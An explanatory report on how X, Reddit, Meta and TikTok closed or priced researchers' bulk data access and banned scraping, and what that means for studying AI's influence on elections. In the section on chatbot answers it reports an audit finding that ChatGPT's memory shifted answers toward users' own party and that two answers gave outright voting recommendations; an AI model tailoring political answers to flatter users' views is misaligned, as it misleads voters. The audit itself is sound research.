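# Platform Restrictions on Bulk Data Access and the Independent Study of AI's Influence on Public Debate

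## What outside researchers study and what data they need

Online platforms such as Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, YouTube and X use artificial intelligence to choose what their users see, and they also carry AI-generated text and images. To measure how this affects public debate, researchers need the platform companies' records of which posts appeared, who saw them, and which settings put them there. For many years outsiders could get some of these records for free. Since 2023 several companies have closed that access or started charging for it, while the European Union has begun to require some access under its Digital Services Act.

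Outside researchers study questions such as whether a platform's algorithms favour one candidate, which arose in Brazil's presidential election of October 2026. The campaign of President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva suspected Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, of interfering in favour of his runoff rival, Senator Flávio Bolsonaro. Ribeiro (2026) reported in *Meta admits "technical issues" hurt Lula online. His campaign sees bias* that Meta acknowledged that "technical issues" had curbed the reach of Lula's content but denied that its algorithms favoured Bolsonaro. According to Panamerican Dispatch's *Meta Acknowledges the Reduced Reach of Lula's Profiles* (2026), the electoral court gave the company 48 hours to respond, and Meta answered that its algorithms were neutral and auditable.

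An audit would have to start with the full list of posts by both campaigns. It would then need exposure data showing which users saw which posts, how high in the feed each post appeared, and whether those users already followed the candidate or received the post as a recommendation. The auditor would also want a dated log of changes to the ranking algorithm and restrictions on each account, since a fall in reach on the day of a software fault means something different from a fall with no recorded cause. Measuring the fault's effect would require estimating what the same users would have seen without it. Outsiders can see the posts, but the company holds almost all the other data.

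In the Brazilian case, much of the evidence came from admissions and leaks. Morales (2026), in *Meta Admits Lula Glitches, Denies Bias*, reported that Meta said about 70% of the measures on Lula's accounts followed court orders, and that it admitted a one-hour advertising shutdown and a bug in view counts. A week later, Morales (2026), in *Leaked Meta Files Show Lula Glitches Persist*, described a report in which the group CTRL+Z, drawing on internal Meta files, found that the faults affected only Lula's Instagram. Researchers can use a fault log to establish that something broke and for whom, but not whether it was intentional or how many voters missed a post. The view-count bug is a particular problem for outside researchers because view counts are the closest thing to exposure data that platforms publish.

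Graham and Andrejevic (2024) had to rely on engagement counts when they studied whether X was boosting its owner, Elon Musk, before the 2024 US election. They compared engagement with posts by Musk and by other prominent political accounts from January to October. After mid-July, when Musk endorsed Donald Trump, his view counts rose by 138%, against 57% for the others. Iyer (2024) explains the method in *New Research Points to Possible Algorithmic Bias on X*. One statistical test identified the date when Musk's numbers departed from their earlier average, and a second (difference-in-differences) subtracted the other accounts' rise from his. The second test assumes that all the accounts would have grown in parallel if X had changed nothing, which is doubtful here. Musk made his endorsement on the day a gunman tried to kill Trump, and a surge of real interest in Musk would look the same in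 the counts as a hidden boost. Graham and Andrejevic concede that nobody can tell the two apart for certain without access to the company's systems.

### Three kinds of AI-driven effect

Researchers have studied ranking more closely than any other effect. A recommender system is the algorithm, usually a machine-learning model, that chooses and orders what each user sees. *Auditing Political Exposure Bias* (Ye, Luceri and Ferrara, 2024) reports that X's system scores each post with a neural network of about 48 million parameters, which estimates how likely the user is to engage with the post. Roughly half of the posts in the main timeline came from accounts the user did not follow. X published part of the code in 2023, but researchers cannot tell from code alone what any one person saw, because the output also depends on that person's history.

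Ye and colleagues therefore generated their own exposure data. They ran 120 sockpuppet accounts (accounts that researchers create to record what a platform shows) and measured how often each author appeared per 1,000 posts, giving more weight to posts near the top. Thirty of the accounts followed nobody. Among the 20 authors X recommended most to those accounts, right-leaning authors made up 30.16% of exposure and left-leaning authors 12.92%. The sockpuppets never clicked on or replied to anything, so the result describes what X first shows a new user and may not hold for someone who has used it for years.

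A skewed feed may also reflect what is popular. In *Systematic partisan content skews in TikTok during the 2024 US elections*, Ibrahim, Jang and colleagues (2026) adjusted for engagement and found that Republican-seeded accounts still received about 11.5% more content from their own side than Democratic-seeded accounts did. To make this adjustment, researchers need engagement figures for each recommended video as well as the list of recommendations.

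Researchers can test most clearly whether ranking changes people's views by assigning feeds at random. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports a 2023 experiment that did this with 4,965 US users. Among people who had been using the chronological feed, about seven weeks on the algorithmic feed shifted views on policy and current events by 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect, probably because it had already led people to follow conservative activists, whom they kept following afterwards. The team could observe whom people followed only because 2,387 participants let it collect that list from their accounts.

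Companies constantly run similar experiments (A/B tests) on their own users. Researchers asked for the results of those tests, among other things, when the EU drew up its access rules, according to a lecture by Katrin Weller of the German research institute GESIS that Bruns (2026) reports in *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act*.

Researchers who study AI-generated content and automated accounts must first identify them, and the text of a post seldom proves what produced it. An original image file may carry a watermark or a record of its origin, so researchers need that file rather than a compressed copy. The useful evidence about an account is its sign-up details, IP addresses, devices and the software that submits its posts. Fifty accounts that publish the same slogan within a minute may belong to one operator or to a well-organised fan club. A shared device would help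 researchers tell which, but platforms keep such data from the public for sound privacy reasons. Researchers also need records of the platform's enforcement decisions. Melo (2026), in *A Meta está barrando conteúdos políticos nas eleições, mas deixando robôs agirem*, reported that CTRL+Z had collected more than a thousand cases of restrictions and bans on Meta's platforms that October, under a headline that accused Meta of blocking political content while letting bots act. To test that accusation, researchers would need to know how many accounts posting political content, and how many bots, Meta examined and left alone.

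Unlike posts, chatbot answers have no public copy. Each appears in a private conversation and can vary with the model version, the web pages the system retrieves and what the system has stored about the user. Researchers can test part of this process with their own programs. In *Inside AI's election news diet*, Miyazaki and Thompson (2026) traced what five AI models searched for, found and cited on the 2026 US Senate races. But test questions sent from a researcher's program don't show how stored information about a user affects the answers. For *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), the Algorithms+Elections Project instead had 160 users ask the same questions from their own ChatGPT accounts, twice with memory on and twice with it off. In this preliminary analysis, memory moved the answers 0.10 standard deviations towards the user's own party, a small shift that an audit without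 real accounts could not have found.

It is much less clear how many people receive such answers. The same project cites survey estimates that 8% to 40% of US adults have used AI for election information, depending on how the question is worded. The companies' usage logs would narrow that range considerably.

The table sets typical questions beside the records that would answer them.

| AI-driven effect | Question | Records needed | What outsiders can observe |
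|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking | Did the feed favour one candidate? | All posts by the candidates, exposure per post, dated ranking settings and account restrictions | Posts, public counts, feeds of sockpuppets and volunteers |
| Ranking | Did the feed change opinions? | Random assignment of feeds with surveys, or the platform's own test results | Experiments with paid volunteers |
| AI-generated content | What share of the election images people saw came from AI? | A random sample of images with original files, plus views | Images that a search happens to return |
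| Automated accounts | Does one operator run these accounts? | Sign-up data, IP addresses, devices, posting software | Texts, posting times, public profiles |
| Chatbot answers | What do voters read when they ask for advice? | A random sample of conversations, with model version and memory state | Test questions, conversations that volunteers share |

### Why researchers need data in bulk

Researchers collect platform data in two main ways. One is through an application programming interface (API), which lets a program request data from a platform in bulk. For example, a program might request every public post published between two dates that contains a candidate's name, and receive a structured file with texts, times, authors and counts. The other is scraping, the automated collection of data from the pages or feeds that a platform shows its users. Scraping does not require an API, but it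 captures only what the platform displays, in the order the platform chooses.

Both methods mostly yield public data, such as open posts and profiles. Non-public data include private messages, individual viewing histories, account signals and internal test results. Bruns notes that platforms and researchers still dispute where the line between the two falls. Users can give researchers some non-public data about themselves, a practice called data donation. For the rest, researchers need the company's cooperation or a legal order.

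A few hundred screenshots can prove that something happened, but researchers need the total number of posts to establish how common it was. Suppose a researcher searches a platform for AI-generated images of a candidate and finds 500 in September and 1,000 in October. If users posted 50,000 images of the candidate in September and 200,000 in October, the AI-generated share fell from 1% to 0.5% even though the count doubled. Researchers also need view counts to measure exposure. If the October images drew 40 million views in total, the 1,000 AI-generated ones would account for 0.05% of what people saw if they drew 20,000 views, and 20% if they drew 8 million.

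Studying rare events also requires large samples. A random sample of 2,000 images from that October would contain about ten generated ones, and the resulting estimate could lie anywhere between roughly 0.2% and 0.9%, which nearly reaches September's level. With 20,000 images, the range shrinks to about 0.4% to 0.6%. The same problem arose in the ChatGPT audit, which found an outright voting recommendation in 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice. Screenshots of those two answers would have looked alarming on their own, but among 576 answers they look like a rare lapse. Two cases are also far too few to show which users are likely to receive such a recommendation.

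Comparison over time also requires bulk data, covering longer periods than most studies do. Clementson (2026), in *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe*, argues that people who post learn from ranked feeds what spreads, which gradually changes the information available to everyone. An experiment that alters the feeds of a few thousand users for some weeks would miss this effect, because its treatment and control groups draw on the same altered supply. To detect it, researchers would need a consistent record of posts and their reach over several years, collected as events happen. Users and platforms delete posts, so a later download would be missing the most contentious material.

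### Independent, company-approved and company-run studies

A study is independent when researchers outside the company choose the question, control the analysis and can publish without needing the company's consent. Employees conduct company-run studies, while outsiders conduct company-approved studies in which the company decides who receives data, which data they receive, or on what terms. These categories can overlap. An academic who uses a platform's official research interface may be free to study any question but still depend on the company for every record.

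The study of X by Gauthier and colleagues shows the benefits and drawbacks of working without a platform's cooperation. Around the 2020 US election, academics working with Meta replaced the algorithmic feed on Facebook and Instagram with a chronological one and detected no effect on political attitudes. Gauthier's team also found no effect on attitudes when it switched X's algorithm off, which suggests that Meta's involvement does not explain the earlier result. The team's new finding came from switching the algorithm on, which it could test because X let users choose their own feed. But its sample was smaller than a platform could have supplied, and for most participants it had to rely on their own reports that they had stayed on the assigned feed. X could also have changed the algorithm during the study without the team knowing.

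When companies decide which researchers get access, they may favor those they expect to be agreeable. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (2025) recommends that independent boards, free of competing interests, decide who may enter the secure facilities that hold sensitive platform data. It also warns that, even with access, independent researchers will never match the resources of the companies they study.

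### Access before 2023

Twitter, as X was called until 2023, was for years the easiest large platform to study. A free stream supplied about 1% of all public tweets as they appeared, and from 2021 an academic programme let approved researchers search the full public archive and collect up to 10 million tweets a month. In *RIP Twitter API*, Murtfeldt, Paik and colleagues (2024) counted 33,306 studies based on Twitter data between 2006 and 2024, on subjects from crisis response to misinformation. These interfaces provided posts and public counts but no record of who had seen what, so even in the years of free access an outsider could not have settled a question like the Brazilian one.

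Facebook's early APIs gave access to more personal data, which led to a scandal. In 2013 Aleksandr Kogan, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, built a personality quiz that ran as a Facebook app. Around 300,000 people installed it. Facebook's rules at the time also let apps collect information about their users' friends, so the quiz gathered data from as many as 87 million profiles. Kogan passed data to Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that later worked for Trump's 2016 campaign. Facebook had already stopped apps from collecting friends' data when journalists exposed the affair in March 2018. It then restricted its remaining APIs, including those for pages, groups and events, and many academic projects that had used only public posts lost their source of data.

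The privacy concern behind this tightening is real. An academic took millions of people's data without asking them, and platforms have argued since then that they cannot trust researchers with sensitive records. Bruns's account of Weller's lecture includes the obvious reply that the same companies regularly sell such data. The concern is also stronger for some kinds of data than for others, because friends' profiles and private likes expose people in a way that a senator's public posts do not.

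CrowdTangle, a monitoring tool that Facebook bought in 2016, let approved journalists and academics search posts from public Facebook pages and groups and public Instagram accounts, and see how many reactions, comments and shares each post had drawn. For most posts, it did not show how many people had seen them. *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access* (Boutopoulou, 2026) recounts how Twitter withdrew its free research access in 2023 and Meta shut down CrowdTangle in 2024.

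## How free data access was closed and priced

The closures began at Twitter. In February 2023, a little over three months after Elon Musk bought the company, it announced that anyone who wanted data from its API would have to pay. Fortune (2023) reported two motives, Twitter's need for revenue and Musk's claim that scammers were abusing the free interface. Neither concerned AI training, which later became the usual justification for such charges.

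That month Twitter also told researchers by email that it would end its free academic access programme, The Japan Times reported. Academics had found the programme unusually reliable. *This Sample seems to be good enough!* (2022) tested it with a wide variety of search terms and found that it returned almost every matching tweet.

Twitter published its new prices on 29 March, after several delays. For $100 a month, a customer could read 10,000 tweets. Michigan Public (2023) reported that a further plan, at $5,000 a month, cost more than most academics could pay. Large collections required an Enterprise contract, which came in three sizes:

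| Posts per month | Price per month | Price per 1,000 posts | Price per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 million | $42,000 | $0.84 | $504,000 |
| 100 million | $125,000 | $1.25 | $1,500,000 |
| 200 million | $210,000 | $1.05 | $2,520,000 |

The price per post was low, but the minimum order was 50 million posts. A researcher who wanted only the old academic allowance of 10 million would have paid $4.20 for every thousand posts used. A Starting Grant from the European Research Council, a generous award for an early-career academic, normally pays up to €1.5 million over five years. The smallest Enterprise contract would have used up the whole grant in a little over three years.

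Twitter had also given researchers low-cost access to the Decahose, a live sample of 10% of all tweets. The Coalition for Independent Technology Research, a group of academics, journalists and civil-society researchers, wrote in an open letter that the largest Enterprise package contained a fifth as many tweets as the Decahose and cost about 400 times as much. That makes each tweet about 2,000 times as expensive. Nieman Lab's *Among all of his mistakes, don't forget Elon Musk is singlehandedly crushing* (2023) includes the full letter.

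### What X charges in late 2026

By April 2026, X had replaced its flat-rate plans at $200 and $5,000 a month with payment by use, according to Duong (2026), in *X replaces its $200 entry-level API plan with a pay-per-use model*. X now charges $0.005 for each post a customer reads and $0.010 for each user profile. It sets no minimum but caps these purchases at 3 million posts a month. Anyone who needs more must negotiate an Enterprise contract, for which X publishes no prices, and it lists no academic rate.

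Small studies now cost less than they did in 2023. Ten thousand posts cost $50 instead of $100. A team that wanted 200,000 posts about a candidate, plus the profiles of the 100,000 people who wrote them, would pay $2,000, which many university departments could afford. Large studies cost more, because the price of $5 per thousand posts is four to six times the price under the 2023 Enterprise contracts. A team that bought the monthly maximum would spend $180,000 a year. The old academic allowance of 10 million posts a month was larger than that maximum.

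The billing rules also make it expensive to follow posts over time. According to X's *How billing works*, a customer who retrieves the same post on two different days pays twice. Checking the public counts on 20,000 posts every day for a month would therefore cost $3,000, compared with $100 to collect the posts once.

Researchers have also lost the free stream of about 1% of all public tweets. X's *Enterprise API pricing and custom plans* reserves unfiltered streams for Enterprise customers. Others have to search for particular words or accounts, which helps when they already know what to look for but makes it hard to discover a coordinated campaign whose slogans nobody has noticed, or to estimate what share of all posts come from automated accounts. Scraping might fill the gap, but X's terms forbid it and impose financial penalties for it.

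### Reddit and the loss of Pushshift

Reddit announced its own charges in April 2023 and gave a different reason, that AI companies were training their models on its users' posts without paying. Its chief executive, Steve Huffman, said researchers would still have free access (Fortune, 2023). From July, Reddit charged heavy users $0.24 per 1,000 API requests. The developer of Apollo, a popular app for reading Reddit, estimated his bill at about $20 million a year and closed the app (Bundzylo, 2026). In protest, moderators made nearly 9,000 Reddit communities temporarily inaccessible (Fortune, 2023).

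Academics kept their free API calls but lost Pushshift, the archive that much Reddit research depended on. *The Pushshift Reddit Dataset* (Baumgartner, 2020) described an independent copy of Reddit that updated in real time, went back to the site's beginning and included search tools. Reddit cut off general access to Pushshift in 2023. According to Pushshift's *NCRI Reddit Access*, users must now certify that they are Reddit moderators and will use the data only for moderation.

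Reddit's own API was a poor substitute. In a June 2023 test on 18 current-affairs communities, *PETLP* (2025) found few retrievable posts older than about six months. NetLab, a research group at the Federal University of Rio de Janeiro, later found that the number of posts it could retrieve for the same search term changed with the sort order, and that the API had no filter for custom dates (NetLab UFRJ, *Reddit*). Researchers could not use such results to calculate, for example, how often people had discussed a topic in the month before an election. Huffman had promised free access, but free access no longer included the full record.

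Some teams turned to unofficial copies. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026), a study of communities close to the "Make America Healthy Again" movement, took six years of posts from Arctic Shift, a third-party archive that mirrors Pushshift's data. *Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (2026) combined Pushshift with the official API to study 137,154 posts by 89,346 people about their experiences with the chatbot. In January 2026, its team used the API to get current vote and comment counts for every post, which an old archive cannot provide. The team used Reddit partly because OpenAI's usage data were unavailable, and warned that people who post there are a very imperfect stand-in for all ChatGPT users.

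Reddit is now closing that API to the public as well. In November 2025 it began requiring approval for every new API user. In August 2026 it said it would keep supporting limited public access, but eight weeks later it announced an end date. Rijo (2026), in *Reddit to halt public Data API access in March 2027*, gives the timetable. Reddit stopped taking new requests on 31 October 2026, will start removing unregistered users on 12 January 2027, and will end the remaining public access in March. Partners with written agreements are exempt. Reddit also set 13 November 2026 as the end date for its RSS feeds, which let software check a page for new posts without logging in. It said scrapers were abusing them.

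The main route left for academics is Reddit for Researchers, which is free for approved non-commercial projects for up to a year, according to Bundzylo. Reddit built it with OpenMined, an organisation that develops privacy software. In an undated progress report, *Reddit for Researchers Beta Program is Growing!*, OpenMined counted "dozens of researchers", some of them working on political discourse and the detection of AI-generated content. Researchers who want to follow a debate over several years will depend on Reddit to renew their access.

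Businesses need a contract with Reddit, which publishes no commercial rate. The $0.24 figure is still quoted, but it dates from 2023, and a customer today may pay a quite different price.

### Meta closes CrowdTangle

Meta closed CrowdTangle on 14 August 2024, twelve weeks before the US presidential election. It directed academics and non-profit researchers to apply for access to its Meta Content Library and, unlike Twitter, did not charge for the data. Most of the journalists who had used CrowdTangle did not qualify for the library.

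The closure also affected people who had never held a CrowdTangle account, because other tools relied on it for data. Communalytic, a tool for analysing online discussions, had collected its Facebook and Instagram data through CrowdTangle, according to Social Media Lab's *Communalytic Can Now Collect Historical Reddit Data*. Communalytic has a free edition for students and a paid one for larger academic projects.

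### How much research was lost

The Coalition for Independent Technology Research produced the first estimate of the threat to research projects before Twitter's new prices took effect. Researchers who answered its questionnaire listed more than 250 projects that the change would endanger, on subjects including elections, public health and the spread of false information. The Coalition also counted at least 76 long-term efforts, such as dashboards and software that other people relied on. These were predictions by people who had good reason to oppose the change, and some of the projects may have survived.

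Later in 2023 the Coalition surveyed researchers about the effects. Columbia Journalism Review's *Q&A* (2023) reports that among 167 respondents, more than 100 projects had been cancelled, halted or moved to other platforms. About half of the respondents feared legal action if they continued to study X. The Coalition campaigns for data access, and researchers whose work had collapsed were more likely to answer than those who had finished collecting their data. The results show that the change disrupted at least a hundred or so projects, but not what proportion of Twitter research that was. Projects that moved to another platform may also have produced equally useful work.

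Many respondents planned to move to another platform, and they most often named Reddit. Anyone who moved there and relied on the public API now has until March 2027.

Publication counts, unlike surveys, don't depend on who chooses to answer. Murtfeldt and colleagues searched eight databases and found that the number of studies using Twitter data grew by a median of 25% a year from 2006 to 2023, but fell by 13% after Twitter began charging for data access. If the number had grown by 25% instead, it would have been about 44% higher than it was (1.25 / 0.87 ≈ 1.44).

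That comparison probably overstates the damage in some ways. The median covers Twitter's early years, when research started from almost nothing, and growth may have been slowing by 2022 anyway. Some academics would also have left for TikTok whatever Twitter charged. But the comparison may also understate the damage, because studies take a long time to publish, and Murtfeldt and colleagues point out that much of the 2024 work probably used pre-closure data. A count of studies about other platforms over the same years would help separate these explanations.

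Some losses directly affected the study of automated accounts. Researchers at Indiana University had built Botometer, a tool that estimated whether a Twitter account was a bot, and Musk had cited it. It stopped working in its original form when it lost access to the API. *Auditing the Compliance and Enforcement of Twitter's Advertising Policy* (2023) describes a team that was still collecting data when it lost its free access and the source attribute, a field that named the application used to post each tweet. The field was one of the few technical clues to automation that Twitter had shown outsiders.

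Checking other people's results has become harder too. X lets academics share post identification numbers for non-commercial research, but not the full data. Researchers criticised this limit in a paper covered by Times Higher Education's *Restrictions on social media data harming research, says paper* (2023). A second team must retrieve every post again, which for a study of 10 million posts would cost $50,000 at today's listed price and take four monthly billing periods under the cap. Posts that users had deleted in the meantime would be missing.

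### Whether AI licensing justifies the charges

Reddit's argument about AI makes commercial sense, because AI developers have little reason to pay for data they can download in bulk for free. In 2024 Reddit licensed its posts to Google, for a reported $60 million a year, and to OpenAI.

Research archives can also be used to train AI models. Meta trained its OPT language models, released in 2022, partly on Reddit posts from the Pushshift archive. Reddit therefore had reason to worry about an archive that anyone could download, even if academics had built it for research.

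Licensing is still a small part of Reddit's business. Reddit's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $895 million, according to EconoTimes' *Reddit Revenue Rises 53% as Search Referrals Fall Further* (2026), and $847 million of that came from advertising, according to Rijo's *Reddit ad revenue gains 54% to $847m as daily users stall* (2026). That leaves about $48 million, or 5%, for everything else, including data licences. Advertising also gives Reddit a reason to restrict outside access, because people who read posts through another app may not see its advertisements. When Reddit decided to test a version of the site that only logged-in users can read, its aims included better advertising and less AI scraping, according to Vargas's *Reddit Is Going Login Only. Blame Google* (2026).

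Neither motive explains why a non-commercial researcher should pay. Such a researcher is not a lost licensing customer and, by Reddit's own pricing, costs little to serve. Bundzylo calculates that collecting 50,000 posts with about 30 comments each would take at least 50,600 API calls. At Reddit's 2023 rate, those calls would cost $12.14. The same number of posts and replies would cost $7,750 on X.

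Platforms could treat AI companies and researchers differently, and to some extent they already have. Twitter ran a separate academic programme until 2023. That year, Reddit classed model training as commercial use but let non-commercial researchers keep their access if they agreed not to release sensitive data, according to Search Engine Journal. Stevie Chancellor, a computer scientist quoted by the University of Minnesota, made the same distinction when she criticised Reddit's fees. She said AI companies were exploiting the data for profit, but researchers and students should have free and easy access.

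A research tier would need rules against passing data on and a way to detect violations. Volume limits would also help. The Coalition's figure of a billion tweets a month for the Decahose implies about 10 billion tweets a month in total. An academic with the old allowance could collect about 0.1% of them, so copying a single month would take a thousand such accounts with no overlap. For more sensitive data, a company could let researchers run their analysis in a secure environment without downloading anything. Reddit and OpenMined describe this approach in OpenMined's *Announcing our Partnership with Reddit to Expand Privacy-Preserving Researcher Access*.

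The AI argument therefore supports charging AI developers and restricting what researchers do with the data, but not X's policy of charging academics the same rate as everyone else. Deciding who counts as a researcher is the harder problem with a research tier. OpenMined has said it is working to set up an external board to approve requests for Reddit's data, which would take at least part of that decision away from Reddit.

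## Scraping bans and penalties in platform contracts

Researchers who cannot pay for API access may turn to scraping. X, Meta, TikTok, Reddit and YouTube all forbid it in their terms of service, and none makes a general exception for research.

### How the terms bind a researcher

Users agree to X's contract by using the service, without signing anything. The November 2024 version, reproduced in X Corp.'s *California Terms of Service Report* (2025), reads, "By using the Services you agree to be bound by these Terms." TikTok's *Terms of Service* (2026) apply even to people who watch videos without an account.

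US courts do not always accept this. They usually enforce terms when a user clicked a button to agree or to open an account and could see a link to the terms beside it. When the only notice was a link at the bottom of a page, courts have often refused to enforce the terms unless the user knew about them. A researcher who logs in is therefore almost certainly bound, while one who scrapes public pages without an account can argue that the terms do not apply. That argument is weaker for an academic who studies X than for a casual visitor, because the academic has probably read the terms.

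The companies can also change the contract on their own. X announced its latest revision in September 2026 and treats anyone who kept using the site from 9 October as having agreed to it (*Updates to our Terms of Service*, 2026). A user who closes an account remains liable for earlier breaches. Researchers therefore need to know which version applied on the day they collected data, but this can be difficult to establish. *From (almost) open to heavily restricted data access* (Golland, Watteler and colleagues, 2026) notes that platform policies are hard to locate and may disappear when a company replaces them.

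Until September 2023, Twitter's terms allowed crawling that followed its robots.txt file, which lists the pages that automated programs may visit. The company then banned crawling and scraping "in any form, for any purpose" without its written consent, according to TechRadar's *Twitter's Terms of Service now bans AI data scraping* (2023). Meta's *Terms of Service* forbid automated collection whether or not the collector has logged in. Facebook's developer guidance, *Automated Data Collection*, extends the rule to accidental and unsuccessful attempts. Reddit treats any collection without explicit permission as a violation. YouTube's terms, in the version of December 2023, still exempt public search engines that follow its robots.txt file, but this exception doesn't cover university researchers.

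| Platform | What the company forbids | Exceptions | Courts named for its claims against a US user |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | Crawling or scraping in any form, for any purpose | Prior written consent | Texas |
| Meta (Facebook) | Automated access or collection, with or without a login | Prior permission | Northern District of California or San Mateo County |
| TikTok (US) | Automated extraction in any form, for any purpose | Written approval | Central District of California or Los Angeles County |
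| Reddit | Scraping and other unauthorised collection | Explicit permission | San Francisco |
| YouTube | Access by robots, botnets or scrapers | Written permission; search engines that follow robots.txt | Santa Clara County |

The TikTok row applies only to the United States, where a new joint venture took over the service in January 2026 and issued separate terms (Duong and Naidu, 2026, *TikTok rewrites all US terms following the transfer of its USA operations*).

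Other clauses restrict the methods researchers use when they have no API access. Meta allows each person one account, under the name they use in everyday life, so a researcher who sets up sockpuppet accounts on Facebook breaks the contract before collecting any data. Reddit bans creating accounts with scripts or AI agents. A browser extension that copies a volunteer's feed can fall under a ban on automated collection, even if the volunteer has agreed to it.

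People who help a researcher can also be liable. X forbids its users to help others break its terms, for example by distributing products that make a breach possible. Meta and TikTok have similar rules. A programmer who publishes a free scraping tool could therefore be in breach without running it. But a contract binds only those who have accepted it, so X would first have to show that the programmer had used X.

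The choice of court mainly affects the cost of a dispute. If X sued a sociologist in Michigan, the sociologist would need lawyers in Texas, however weak the claim. X's October 2026 revision adds a jury trial waiver, where the law permits one, and sends disputes to arbitration if the Texas courts are unavailable. X and Meta also reserve the right to sue a user in the user's home country. For users in the EU and the UK, X's terms specify Irish courts and Irish law, although X now acknowledges that this cannot remove mandatory protections where the user lives.

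European law overrides some of these bans. Under EU copyright rules, a research organisation may copy works for text and data mining if it has lawful access to them, and a company cannot remove that right by contract. The European Commission has also found that X may not apply its scraping ban to researchers who have a right to access public data under the DSA.

### X's charge of $15,000 per million posts

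In November 2024 X added a liquidated-damages clause, which sets the compensation for a breach in advance. Anyone who breaks the terms and requests, views or accesses more than a million posts within 24 hours owes $15,000 per million posts, or €15,000 under the European terms. X kept the clause in its January 2026 terms, as CryptoSlate's *X claims the right to share your private AI chats with everyone* reported, and in its October 2026 terms. *Liquidated Damages for Excessive Post Access*, a record by the contract-monitoring service ConductAtlas, lists the clause as unique among 352 platforms.

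Suppose a team scrapes 10 million posts in one day. X could claim $150,000 (10 × $15,000). If the team spread the same collection evenly over 30 days, it would take about 333,000 posts a day, and the clause would not apply. The team would still have broken the scraping ban, so X could close its accounts, seek a court order to stop the scraping, and sue for any loss X could prove.

The clause therefore penalises speed more than volume. A historian compiling an archive can stay under the threshold, but someone who wants to watch a bot campaign unfold on election night may not be able to. At the 2023 volume of roughly 10 billion tweets a month, a team scraping to replace the free stream of 1% of all public tweets would collect about 3.3 million posts a day. It would risk penalties of about $50,000 a day, or $1.5 million a month.

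The charge works out to $15 per thousand posts, which is three times X's current API price of $5 and 12 to 18 times the price under the 2023 Enterprise contracts.

The clause applies to "any 24-hour period," which need not begin at midnight, so a team that takes 600,000 posts one evening and 600,000 the next morning crosses the threshold. It also counts posts that a program requests but never saves. It does not specify how to charge for part of a million, so 1.9 million posts might cost $15,000 or $28,500. If several hundred volunteers install the same browser extension, X might try to combine their totals, which the clause neither clearly allows nor clearly excludes.

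Liability is joint and several, so X could demand the full amount from any one of the people responsible. A doctoral student who wrote the code for the $150,000 collection could have to pay the whole amount and then recover the others' shares from them. The 2024 clause covered anyone who induced or facilitated a breach. The 2026 wording, "induce or knowingly facilitate", should protect a cloud company that unwittingly hosts a scraper, but it gives less protection to a supervisor who approved the project or a colleague who supplied accounts. By contrast, X's 2024 terms capped its own liability to US users at the greater of $100 or what they had paid in the previous six months.

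Researchers can also face a lawsuit after their project ends. X's *Updates to our Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025) announced new details on how long each side has to start a claim. Under the October 2026 terms, each side has one year for federal claims and two years and a day for state claims, according to ConductAtlas' *X Terms of Service*. Breach of contract normally falls under state law, so X could wait until a team had published its findings before deciding whether to sue.

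### Whether courts would enforce the charge

Courts enforce a fixed sum in a contract if it compensates for a loss, but not if it punishes. X's terms call the $15,000 a reasonable estimate of its damages and "not a penalty", but judges consider a clause's effect as well as its label.

Texas courts ask whether the loss was difficult to estimate when the parties made the contract and whether the sum it set was a reasonable forecast of that loss. In *Phillips v. Phillips* (1991), the Texas Supreme Court refused to enforce a clause that set compensation at ten times the actual loss. In *FPL Energy v. TXU* (2014), the loss had been hard to predict, but the court rejected clauses that would have produced about $29 million because the gap between that sum and the actual loss of about $6 million was too wide.

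X has a reasonable case on the first question. The harm to a platform from a scraped post is hard to estimate, since it might include server load, lost API sales and weaker control over users' data. The charge also rises with the number of posts, which makes it look more like compensation than a flat fine would.

The second question depends on what a court counts as X's actual loss. If every scraped post is a lost sale at the listed price, the charge is three times the loss, a smaller gap than in the *FPL* case. If the proper comparison is a bulk contract at 2023 prices, the charge is at least 12 times the loss. If the scraper is an academic who could never have paid, X's only loss is the cost of serving the pages. Texas law requires the party challenging the clause to prove the gap between the charge and the loss, so the researcher would need evidence about X's costs that only X holds.

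X has weakened its position by reserving the right to claim damages on top of the fixed sum. If the $15,000 were a true estimate of the loss, X would have little reason to ask for more. Courts in Florida and Illinois have refused to enforce clauses that let one side choose between the fixed sum and its actual loss, although Texas judges need not follow those rulings.

Irish courts, which would hear many European disputes, also distinguish a genuine advance estimate of loss from a penalty. EU consumer law offers some further protection against disproportionate compensation, but an academic who collects data for work may not qualify as a consumer.

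No court is known to have ruled on X's clause. The Knight Institute (2024), a free-speech organisation at Columbia University, linked it to X's failed lawsuit against the Center for Countering Digital Hate, in which the only damages X could identify came from the group's protected speech. A charge based on the number of posts would not depend on damages from speech. Alex Abdo, the institute's litigation director, predicted that the new terms would stifle research. The clause could do so even if it is invalid, because a university's lawyers have to weigh a possible six-figure claim against the value of one project.

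### Contracts for official access

Researchers who use an official interface avoid the scraping ban but accept another contract, which can bind them more tightly. According to conference notes on snurb.info, the law usually covers scraping for research, whereas anyone who uses an API accepts the platform's terms for it. X treats developers as bound once they click to accept or simply access the licensed material. *TikTok updates its Developer Terms to introduce Commercial Content Library access* (Sifaoui, 2025) reports that TikTok tightened its acceptance clause and clarified the permitted research purposes in December 2025.

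Some of these contracts have let the company see papers before publication. TikTok's first research terms, issued in February 2023, required researchers to send it their work 30 days in advance, a rule it relaxed after academics objected. A brief check for personal data is defensible, because a careless table or quotation can identify a private user. A power to remove confidential information is more troubling. In 2021, a Princeton University team turned down Facebook's data on how advertisers had targeted political ads because the contract included such a power. The team feared that Facebook could use it to suppress findings about how its advertising system worked.

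Deletion requirements protect users who change their minds, but they can destroy evidence. X requires developers to remove posts that have disappeared from the site, within 24 hours if X asks. Reddit's *Responsible Builder Policy* requires researchers to rerun their queries on the latest data export so that their findings reflect deletions. TikTok's 2023 terms required researchers to refresh their data at least every 15 days and delete whatever was no longer available. Under TikTok's standard quota of 100,000 records a day, a team could refresh at most 1.5 million records in that time, even if it collected nothing new.

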